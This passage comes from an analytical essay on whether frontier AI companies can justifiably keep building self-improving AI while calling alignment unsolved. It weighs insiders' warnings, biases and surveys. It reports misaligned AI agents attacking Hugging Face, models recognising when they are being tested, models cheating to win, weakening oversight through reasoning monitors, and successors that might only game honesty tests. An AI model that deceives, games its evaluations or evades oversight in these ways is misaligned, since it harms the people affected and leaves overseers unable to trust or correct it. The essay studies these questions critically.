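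Amodei's essay offers part of an answer, since it proposes regulating the whole industry instead of relying only on Anthropic's restraint. His rivals' reaction also counts a little against Trent. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed with the essay within hours, which would be odd if they thought its main effect would be to keep Anthropic ahead. But agreeing with an essay doesn't commit anyone to act on it. *paddo* wrote on the day of the CNN interview that Amodei's own agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", although Anthropic has since announced some voluntary steps.

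Amodei has far more money at stake than any of the critics. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly, or nearly $29 billion each. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, though he kept a stake in OpenAI. Leike and Barak did not say in their essays whether they held shares in their employers. Amodei's fortune could bias him for or against a slowdown, which might reduce Anthropic's growth or protect its lead. He rejects a complete halt, which would be much more likely to cost him money.

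## Whether a company can expect superintelligence soon, call alignment unsolved and keep building

Amodei rejects a complete halt, although he wrote in September 2026 that AI had begun helping to build its successors and could outrun people's ability to control it. Critics think these beliefs should lead him to stop. Their argument, which they also make against OpenAI's leaders, has four steps:

1. The company expects AI that can improve itself within a few years.
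2. It says that nobody has a reliable way to align such a system.
3. It says that failure could be catastrophic.
4. It keeps building towards such a system anyway.

The critics conclude that the company is knowingly building something it cannot make safe. The companies' statements support the first three steps of their argument fairly well. The fourth needs qualifying, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it will let AI systems build their successors without human involvement. In November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent that.

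### What the companies expect

In July 2023, OpenAI said it could not control a superintelligent AI and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Its standard for success, given in a footnote, included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. With ten months left, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned, fully self-improving AI, and that nobody could assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities.

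OpenAI's plans for automating research are closer to schedule. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman set targets of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By its own measurements, OpenAI has met the first target, with a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August, its research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

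Anthropic's leaders expect something similar. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. According to The Decoder, part of his evidence is that the tasks models can complete half the time have grown from those that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds, with GPT-3.5, to those that would take roughly twelve hours. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI, which he compared to a country of geniuses, could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further.

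Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has shortened his estimate for the arrival of AGI to two to three years, down from three to five, Hunt (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In July he had called for urgent action in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

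These four forecasts describe different events. An automated researcher that works under supervision would fall well short of Clark's self-training model, and either might arrive before an AI that matches every human ability. But leaders of all three companies consider such systems likely or quite possible within about three years, which is enough for the critics' argument.

The companies also accept that failure could be catastrophic. In 2023, OpenAI wrote of human extinction as a possible outcome. In September 2026, Amodei worried that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

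### Pachocki's essay

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist explained in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) why he thinks alignment is unsolved and why he is still building AI. He distinguished between an AI that tries to accomplish the goal people set it and an AI that holds to good values when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. A model that cheats to win a contest may be pursuing the right goal but lack the values that should have ruled out cheating. Pachocki was mainly concerned about values, because more capable models will face situations less and less like their training.

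He described two ways of training for good values, both with serious weaknesses. One is to reward a model for following written principles. This can work very well on average, but it depends on the training having covered the right situations. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits they had learned to respect in other settings. The other way is to draw on the good behaviour in the human writing that a model first learns from. But if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its decent-seeming thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

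Pachocki doubted that researchers would soon have a good theory of how models carry their values into new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. Until then, researchers have to test and monitor models. He reported that OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading the models' written reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is a strong statement from a chief scientist, but it still allows a lab to continue at maximum speed for a short, unspecified time, and at some unspecified lower speed indefinitely.

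He said OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but stressed that he was not calling a great acceleration of AI research the right collective choice. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and wanted today's voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

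Pachocki called self-improving AI a "natural conclusion" of continued progress, which makes it sound like something a company doesn't choose. But he also wrote in the essay that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics and had given this a lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research were more urgent. So OpenAI does choose which abilities to prioritize, and self-improvement is one of them. Even its alignment team, in OpenAI's *Hello World*, says its job is to work out how to safely develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement".

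### Why the statements are consistent

A company can expect superintelligence soon, call alignment unsolved and keep building without contradicting itself. Suppose a chemical company expects to be able to make a new compound within three years. It does not know how to store the compound safely and believes a leak could kill everyone in the nearest town, but it continues the research. Its beliefs could be sincere and correct. The townspeople would still object, because they think nobody should make such a compound before working out how to store it.

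The critics' argument therefore needs, in addition to its four steps, the norm that no one should build what they cannot make safe. The chemical company might reply that it is not breaking this norm, since it is also researching storage and will not make the compound until that research is finished. AI companies can say something similar, because today's models are not superintelligent and the companies promise to hold back if they cannot make a later model safe.

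This reply works less well for AI than for chemicals. A chemist decides when to make the compound, but an AI developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. Pachocki wrote that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI. Each model also helps to build the next one, so the research brings the dangerous system closer.

The two sides also disagree about what a company should do while it does not know whether it can build AI safely. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Nobody currently knows either way, so a company could continue under Amodei's rule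 but would have to stop under Lifland's. Much of the dispute is therefore about who has to prove their case.

OpenAI's rule is somewhat stricter than Amodei's. The company says it will slow or stop work on any system it finds it can't sufficiently safeguard. But limiting one system doesn't necessarily slow the research as a whole. OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August after seeing signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. OpenAI published these figures itself and sensibly concluded that discussions about pacing should also cover where the freed computing power goes.

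Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a stricter view. He considers it "incredibly evil" by default to try to build a product that massively endangers everyone in the world, and he does not think a chance of solving alignment excuses it. He does not rule out every possible justification, but he thinks a company would at least have to raise the loudest possible alarm and do "dozens of other things", and that Anthropic falls far short of that.

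People accept some risk to bystanders from driving and medical research, so a norm against any unsolved danger would forbid far too much. But drivers and medical researchers do not think they might kill everyone, and a company that does needs an unusually good reason to keep building. The companies offer three reasons: rivals would build superintelligence anyway, AI will help solve alignment in time, and the world needs strong AI for defence.

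### Rivals would build it anyway

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation the world lacked. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

Some simple arithmetic shows what has to be true for this to justify taking part. Let *q* be the chance that the company leads the field when the dangerous systems arrive. Let *d* be how far the chance of catastrophe would fall, in percentage points, if this company led carefully instead of a less careful rival. Let *s* be how many points the company adds to the risk by joining the race and making everyone hurry. Taking part lowers the overall risk if

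*q* × *d* > *s*

Suppose *q* is 0.4 and *d* is 5 points, so the expected benefit is 2 points. Taking part then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 point if *s* is 1 point, but raises it by 1 point if *s* is 3 points, even though the company is equally careful in both cases.

These numbers are illustrative. One could roughly estimate *q* by comparing the companies' current models. Nobody knows *d*, because it depends on how much care helps with an unsolved problem. If every available method fails on superintelligence, *d* could be close to zero even for the most careful company. Nobody knows *s* either, because it depends on what the rivals would have done without the extra competitor.

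Amodei acknowledged the tension in November, writing that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better practices but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has worked, though no one can tell from that record how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic.

He also argues that a careful company can do some good without leading. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, if the company also lowers the risk by 1 point in the 60% of cases where it does not lead, the expected benefit rises from 2 points to 2.6, so taking part would still be a mistake if *s* were 3.

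Even if a company is right to take part, it may be wrong to go at full speed. In the case where *s* is 1 point, the company gains 1 point by taking part. If slowing down somewhat reduced its chance of leading from 0.4 to 0.3 and the risk it adds from 1 point to 0.3 points, the benefit would fall to 1.5 points but the net gain would rise to 1.2. With other numbers, slowing down would be worse, but a company can't defend its speed just by showing that it was right to join.

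Bensinger is suspicious of the argument because he has heard it before. He recalls that when his institute privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, people replied that it was crucial to support Altman and Elon Musk because Hassabis was untrustworthy. He now hears a similar case for Anthropic over OpenAI. His recollection is one side of a private conversation, but it illustrates how each new company founded to be more careful than the last can also become another competitor. He also points out that being marginally better than a rival is different from being "good enough to actually succeed". In the example, a company that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19% could be right to take part, but the world would still face the 19% chance.

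The argument is stronger about China than about other American companies, because the US government could restrain all of those companies together. Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Bensinger objected that believing the United States and China cannot coordinate could easily make it true. He was criticizing Amodei's January essay, and his objection fits Amodei's later position less well, since Amodei now wants the United States to pursue an AI safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

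Lifland also accepts part of the rivals argument. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He then wants a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei both think a determined Chinese effort could justify building, but Lifland would try to reach an agreement first, while Amodei would keep building during the attempt.

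### AI will help solve alignment in time

The hope that AI will solve the problem rests on automated alignment research, which would work roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model that is about as good at alignment research as a skilled person.
2. They align it well enough to do the work honestly, and test whether they have succeeded.
3. They run many copies, which propose ideas, carry out experiments and write up the results.
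4. People check the results with help from other models.
5. Developers use the methods that pass to align a more capable model, which takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.

One reason for optimism, according to Pachocki, is that progress on alignment has often come from general progress in AI. For example, reading a model's reasoning became a useful way to monitor it only once models began to reason in writing. But he also reports that further progress in AI is now making this method less reliable.

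The work is hard to check. Suppose developers ask the model for a way to train an honest successor, and it proposes a method whose successor passes every test of honesty they have. The method may produce honesty, or the first model may have learned to optimize for passing tests and found a method that produces successors that pass them, whether or not they are honest. The developers would see the same results in both cases. This could happen without any plotting by the model, because its training has the weakness that Saunders described.

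People can check some kinds of work without trusting whoever did it, as when they run a program to see whether it is faster. Anthropic could score every attempt against correct answers in its early trial, in which AI agents far outdid two human researchers. Nobody has the correct answers for superintelligence, and the first real test of an alignment method might come when failure is catastrophic. The trial is good evidence that AI can do alignment research when people can measure success, but much weaker evidence about research where they cannot. Pachocki noted that current training generally improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, automated research will probably speed up capabilities before it speeds up the harder parts of alignment.

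Anthropic has some evidence that its models are improving at research judgement, one of those harder abilities. It looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Using a model as the judge is also a small example of the trust problem.

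The amount of work to review is a further obstacle. Anthropic reported that human review had already become a bottleneck for its code. When the company ran an automated reviewer over past code changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. That is useful, but the tool would have missed the rest. Website bugs eventually cause faults that someone can fix, but an error in an alignment method might go unnoticed until a much more capable system was relying on it.

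One partial solution is to deliberately train a model to have a hidden flaw, as OpenAI planned in 2023, and see whether an automated researcher finds it. Developers can check the researcher's answer because they already know the flaw. Success would be encouraging, though natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Developers can also have models from different companies check each other, which makes it less likely that all of them share the same flaw.

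Anthropic describes success as only one possible outcome of full self-improvement. Models might discover solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none. But the rare misalignment in today's models could also compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. The company said it might not manage to build the tools needed to tell which was happening.

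OpenAI's four-year deadline for solving alignment is July 2027, eight months before it hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If that researcher is supposed to do much of the alignment work, the work would happen after the deadline. The automated researcher could also work on making AI more capable, and nobody knows how to build one that helps only with safety.

Amodei thinks that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used it well. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Both could be right, because the risk could fall greatly and still be large.

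Amodei's argument for extra time also weakens the case for building stronger models to study alignment. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is true, alignment researchers have plenty to study in existing models for some time.

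### Strong AI is needed for defence

Pachocki considered defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expected hostile or runaway AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure systems, and thought the world would need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, fight rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

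The argument is not quite circular, because if someone else will build a dangerous system whatever OpenAI does, it makes sense to want a stronger defence first. But this assumes that others will not stop, as does the argument about rivals. If every leading developer slowed down, the threat would grow more slowly and defenders would need less powerful systems. The defence also has to be aligned, as Pachocki says, which depends on solving a problem he says no lab has solved. A misaligned defender with access to critical infrastructure could be worse than no defender.

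Some kinds of defence may not be limited by a lack of stronger models. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reported that the hard part of cyber defence had shifted from finding such flaws to fixing them quickly enough. A more capable model would find more of them, but the people responsible for the software could not yet deal with the ones they had. Better models might also help to write and test fixes, so further progress could still benefit defenders. But the backlog suggests that they could gain a lot from wider use of existing models during a slowdown.

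Defending against an attack in progress is different, because a defender with a much weaker model may lose. Pachocki's argument has some merit here, at least while other developers are advancing. It is a reason to keep defenders ahead of likely attackers and to give them early access to the best models. It does not show that the most capable labs need to move as fast as they can, and Pachocki himself wrote that the need for defence must not "become an excuse for recklessness".

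## What insiders could know and what may bias them

Both sides in these arguments rely on facts that come mostly from inside the companies, such as how fast the models are improving and how carefully they are tested. Outsiders can rarely check these facts, so they have to decide whom to believe. That depends on what a person's job let them see, and on what might have led them to misjudge it or describe it unfairly.

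### What each job lets a person see

The people who have spoken out held very different jobs, which equipped them to judge different charges.

| Job | Examples | What the job lets them see | Charges they can best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Helen Toner | What executives tell the board, and how they react to its decisions | Companies cannot govern themselves |
| Policy adviser | Miles Brundage | Preparations across the whole company | Companies cannot govern themselves; managers neglect safety |
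| Alignment lead | Jan Leike, Evan Hubinger | The state of the research, and what the team asks for and gets | Alignment is unsolved; managers neglect safety |
| Safety researcher | William Saunders, Samuel Marks | Particular tests and experiments, and their deadlines | Alignment is unsolved; managers neglect safety |
| Pretraining researcher | Jacob Coxon | How quickly new models improve, and how the people building them talk | Competition prevents preparation, in part |

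Outside researchers can judge the claim that alignment is unsolved fairly well, because they can read the published methods and test the released models. The main thing they could miss is a solution that a company was keeping secret. Hubinger would probably know of one at Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki of one at OpenAI, and both say the problem is unsolved. Staff know more than outsiders about how their company trains a model's character, because companies publish few of the details, so staff may be better judges of how well today's models are aligned.

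To judge whether managers neglect safety, someone has to know what the safety teams ask for and what they get. An alignment lead knows this, but may not see the competing requests from other teams. Leike knew that his team was short of computing power. An executive who allocated it could have compared his requests with everyone else's, but would also have had a reason to defend the allocation.

Toner saw how OpenAI's executives dealt with the board that was supposed to control them, a position close to ideal for judging whether the company can govern itself. But board members depend on what executives choose to tell them, and may lack the technical knowledge to notice an omission. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and joined its board and safety committee in September 2026, should find omissions easier to notice. Axios quoted him as expecting that people would "permanently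 lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment.

Nobody is well placed to judge how much competition keeps companies from preparing for AGI, because that depends on what rivals would do if one company slowed down. Chief executives know why they made their own decisions, but they benefit most from blaming a rival. Coxon had worked at two competing companies and could compare their cultures, but he couldn't know how either would respond if the other slowed down.

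He was better placed to know about the models themselves. He told Mills that models knowing they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A pretraining researcher could easily see this for himself, and Leike has described the same behaviour in Claude.

### How far ahead the companies' own models are

The models inside AI labs in 2024 may not have been far enough ahead of public ones to explain insiders' alarm. Brundage wrote in October 2024 that there "isn't actually a large gap" between the capabilities inside the labs and those the public could use. A few months earlier, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said in a remark recorded by Willison that the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what people could use for free.

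Both were in a position to know, at least about OpenAI. But the remark was probably truer of late 2024 than of the year before. OpenAI had only just released a first version of its reasoning model o1, and press reports had already described a forerunner in November 2023.

There is now a gap between the models inside AI companies and those the public can use, and outsiders can't measure it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners and withheld it from everyone else, although it published test results about a month after its own staff began using the model. In August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The gap seems to be a matter of months, which would have mattered little when models improved slowly but could matter a great deal if AI is speeding up its own development.

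Even so, secret models probably don't explain most of the alarm. Brundage said he didn't know why people in industry found it easier to feel that AGI was coming, given how little extra evidence they had. One possible explanation is that they use the same models much more heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Someone who spends all day directing such agents may learn things about them that an occasional user wouldn't, even if both have access to the same model.

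Another explanation is that the companies attract people who already expected AGI, and then surround them with others who agree.

### Money, careers and loyalty

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day and that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Employees who hold shares have a reason to think well of the company and to avoid saying things that might frighten investors.

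Employees who leave do not always give up money. Mills pointed out that, unlike Coxon, the Google researchers who had resigned over safety left after years of work, presumably once they owned their stock. A warning that costs the speaker a fortune is good evidence that they mean it, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Critics have career interests too. Joe Benton and Josh Engels left for METR, Brundage started an institute that promotes outside audits, and Steven Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. All of these organisations would matter less if people trusted the companies to look after safety themselves. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He may well be reporting their views accurately,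 but his field benefits from such views. His work may have shaped his own views, though it is at least as plausible that he chose it because he was already worried.

Bias from loyalty is harder to spot because it needn't involve dishonesty. Brundage, who left OpenAI partly to be less biased, was sure his own analysis had been somewhat biased while he worked there. He also noted that people often dismiss industry claims about rapid progress as hype. He gained credibility by leaving but gave up some information about the newest systems. He thought the public evidence was enough to justify urgency.

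A grievance can bias someone in the other direction. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had played a part. A grievance alone is not a good reason to dismiss a complaint, because the event that caused it often also gave the person relevant knowledge, as when a manager has a request refused.

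Contracts mostly affect what the public hears. OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged any criticism, and confidentiality rules still tend to keep critics from giving details. As a result, outsiders often hear an insider's conclusion without the evidence needed to check it.

These biases also affect who is available to speak. People who are very worried about their company are more likely to leave, so judging by those who left will tend to overstate how alarmed the workforce is, and judging by those who remain will tend to understate it. Both groups also chose to join, and someone who thought AGI was a fantasy would have been less likely to apply.

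### Whether staff are out of touch

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote after Coxon's resignation that many staff at the leading labs, especially Anthropic, were "out of touch". His friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agreed that people at the labs worked with a "religious energy". He did not blame most lab staff individually, but thought that anyone living in that environment would end up with a distorted view of technical progress.

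Lambert's main example is recursive self-improvement. The usual argument is that AI already speeds up research and is superhuman in some areas, such as mathematics, so it will work more and more on itself until it is superhuman in all the areas that matter. Lambert expects "lossy" self-improvement instead. He thinks models will become superhuman in more areas but remain weak at intuition and creativity, and that people will still be a bottleneck in building models and deciding how to use a company's resources. In September 2026 he wrote that he had not seen efficiency gains compound in a way that made models drastically smaller and cheaper.

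Lambert also offered a sympathetic explanation of why insiders might overrate AI self-improvement. Many of them bet on AI before almost anyone else and have repeatedly been right. They have earned the right to be heard, and he admitted that they forecast AI's abilities better than he could have. But correctly predicting how far AI would progress with more computing power does not guarantee that they are right about what happens when AI does the research.

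Some evidence from Anthropic itself supports Lambert's view about bottlenecks. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the limit on AI agents' output. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. But the same study found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. And Amodei, who can see training results that Lambert can't, wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Amodei may be out of touch as well, but outsiders can't establish that from his manner.

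A reader of Lambert's post gave probably the best reply to him, arguing that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face without any self-improvement, so the danger of losing control does not depend on it. The reader also guessed that he and Lambert mostly disagreed about where capabilities were heading, since a plateau would be much easier to manage than several more years of progress at the recent pace. If so, Lambert's view that extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing is no better supported than his forecast of capabilities.

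Lambert agrees with the critics more than his description of lab staff suggests. He rejects the prediction of extinction but largely accepts the complaint about priorities. He believed Coxon was sincere and said that a substantial group at the labs held similar views, although he wasn't sure it was a majority. He thought the labs were not watching their models closely enough and doubted that they could stay cautious under financial pressure. He also disclosed an interest of his own. He supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and fears that a serious incident would lead governments to restrict them.

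Newport, a computer scientist, objects that the companies present a narrow and avoidable danger as if it came from AI in general. He thinks the real worry is a particular kind of agent that has hacking tools, uses a model with its safeguards removed, has few limits on its actions, and runs for days without supervision. He says the coding agents that millions of people use are different, and cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of their records that found no high-severity incidents. He thinks the companies could stop developing the dangerous kind with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

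He guesses that they continue because of an ideology of salvation through technology, which has influenced Altman, Amodei and many of their employees. They hope such agents will lead to a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it. He does not believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks they could do enormous harm.

Newport's criticism is useful because it identifies something the companies could stop doing now. But it doesn't really address Hubinger's warning, which was about later systems. The number of coding agents that behave well today is weak evidence about how those systems will behave. Dangerous agents may also be harder to separate from ordinary products than Newport suggests. Customers want agents that can work for longer without help, and Anthropic's employees already can't comfortably read everything their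 agents produce. A company could withhold hacking tools from most agents, but the ability to work for long periods with little supervision is part of what it is selling.

Newport's guess about ideology has some support. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. But the company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If they are right, fewer of its staff share the founders' beliefs than Newport's description implies. People can also reach a correct conclusion through an ideology, so the conclusion still needs checking.

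### Whether talk of extinction is marketing

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that its product is extraordinarily powerful. This is why some people thought Hubinger's post, which appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares, was a calculated advertisement.

Axios replied that prominent people in AI had been giving similar estimates for years, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has no product to sell. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In his testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he called the claim that the concerns are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because they go back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He thought chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but were mostly desperate for something to defuse a race they found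 frightening.

Krueger's history disproves the claim that the companies invented the idea of extinction. A company could still use a sincere belief to sell something, as he concedes. The marketing theory is weakest for the people who spoke in September. Coxon no longer had Anthropic shares to promote, and Hubinger's statement that there was no plan is hard to read as praise for the product. Newport reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus responded by calling for a boycott of both companies' consumer products.

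Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a document, so the warning is unlikely to be marketing, but it is also weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is.

Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted his thread, according to Interconnects. Lambert also suspected, without giving evidence, that Coxon had told AI safety advocates in advance and asked them to spread the thread, but he called this normal practice. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert described all this as opportunistic media coordination, and did not think anyone involved had expected the thread to spread so widely. The planning helps explain how the warning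 reached so many people, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is correct.

Some people attacked Coxon personally, citing details such as his account's metadata. Lambert thought these attacks helped no one. Coxon's short tenure at Anthropic is a more relevant criticism. It makes him a weak witness to that company's record, but it matters less for his claims about OpenAI, which he joined in 2023, or about what researchers at both companies told him they believed.

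### How much a warning should count

Outsiders may learn little from even a sincere and well-informed warning, because someone at a large company will probably give one whether or not the company is on track to be ready for AGI. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, and each has a 0.1% chance of giving a public warning in any year if the company is on track and a 0.3% chance if it is not. The company can then expect about two warnings a year in the first case and six in the second.

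The chance that nobody speaks out is 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times if the company is on track, or about 14%. That leaves an 86% chance of at least one warning. The other figures come from the same kind of calculation:

| Warnings in a year | If the company is on track | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 86% | 99.8% |
| Exactly one | 27% | 1.5% |
| Exactly six | 1.2% | 16% |

Someone who thinks the company is equally likely to be on track or not, and then learns only that at least one employee has given a warning, should raise the chance that it is not on track from 50% to about 54%. If they learn instead that there were exactly six warnings, they should raise it from 50% to about 93%, because six warnings are about 13 times as likely if the company is not on track. If there was exactly one warning, they should lower the chance below 50%, because the other 1,999 people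 did not give one.

The size of the company also affects how to interpret a count of warnings. At the same rates, a company with 5,000 staff would produce about five warnings a year if it were on track and about fifteen if it were not. Six warnings in a year would then be about 30 times more likely if the company were on track. Counts of departures from large companies therefore mean little unless we also know how many people work there and how often they would speak out even if the company were on track.

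Nobody knows these rates, and they can change for reasons unrelated to safety. When OpenAI's contracts put at risk the shares of anyone who criticised it, staff might have stayed quiet even if the company was badly unprepared.

The example also wrongly assumes that each person decides independently. Coxon had discussed leaving with many colleagues, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton all supported him within days. If each independent warning prompted five colleagues to speak who would otherwise have said nothing, six warnings would come from one independent decision and would be no better evidence than one warning in the example. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is an even clearer case, since more than a thousand people signed the same text after an organised drive for signatures.

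In practice, copying is less complete than this. A colleague may compare the warning with what they know from their own work before joining in, and may add something new. Coxon, a pretraining researcher, could not say with much authority whether Anthropic had a plan for superintelligence. Hubinger could, so his reply gave readers more evidence than a repeat of Coxon's thread would have.

### What surveys of staff can add

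A poll can reach staff who would never post their views online. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

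The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the study (박정환, 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*). This fits Brundage's suspicion that insiders don't see current systems very differently from outsiders. Staff and the public also linked AI's effect on their own jobs to higher unemployment in much the same way. They disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and how much time it would save. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time a task took to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

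Sacher and colleagues surveyed 1,334 staff from all departments and did not weight the answers, so the results may not represent the whole company. The 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 39% and 91%.

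The public's answers were fairly stable. When the pollster asked a new sample the same questions in late September, after Coxon's thread, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%. The rise may have had nothing to do with Coxon.

The agreement of nine in ten staff shows that expecting rapid progress is normal inside Anthropic and not confined to a few alarmed researchers. But these staff read the same internal messages, use the same tools and chose to join the same company, so their agreement does not amount to more than a thousand independent forecasts. Agreement between people with different interests is more persuasive. Coxon had resigned, Hubinger had stayed, and Pachocki was helping to run a rival company, yet all three considered alignment unsolved.

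Polls of the wider field give a different impression from the resignations. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Wiblin in September 2025 that surveys had found the American public worried and AI experts far more optimistic. So expertise in AI does not by itself produce alarm, although those surveys predate the events of 2026. In June 2026, 52% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% felt more excited than concerned.

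Much of the public's concern about AI has little to do with Coxon's. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that the most common fear was job loss (64%), followed by people becoming mentally dependent on AI. Concerned members of the public may therefore want very different things from an AI company than an alignment researcher does.

None of these surveys measured whether a frontier company's staff thought their employer was ready for AGI or on track to be. Anthropic's poll of its staff covered AI's abilities, adoption and autonomy, the time it saves and whether displaced workers find new jobs. An anonymous poll on readiness, run by an outside body at several companies with results broken down by job, would show whether the staff who know most about each problem are also the most worried about it.

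## Whether events have borne the warnings out

Outsiders can also judge insiders by comparing their predictions with what happened. By December 2026, the first warnings from OpenAI's staff were more than two years old. Some included forecasts specific enough to check, and a series of incidents in 2026 had tested others.

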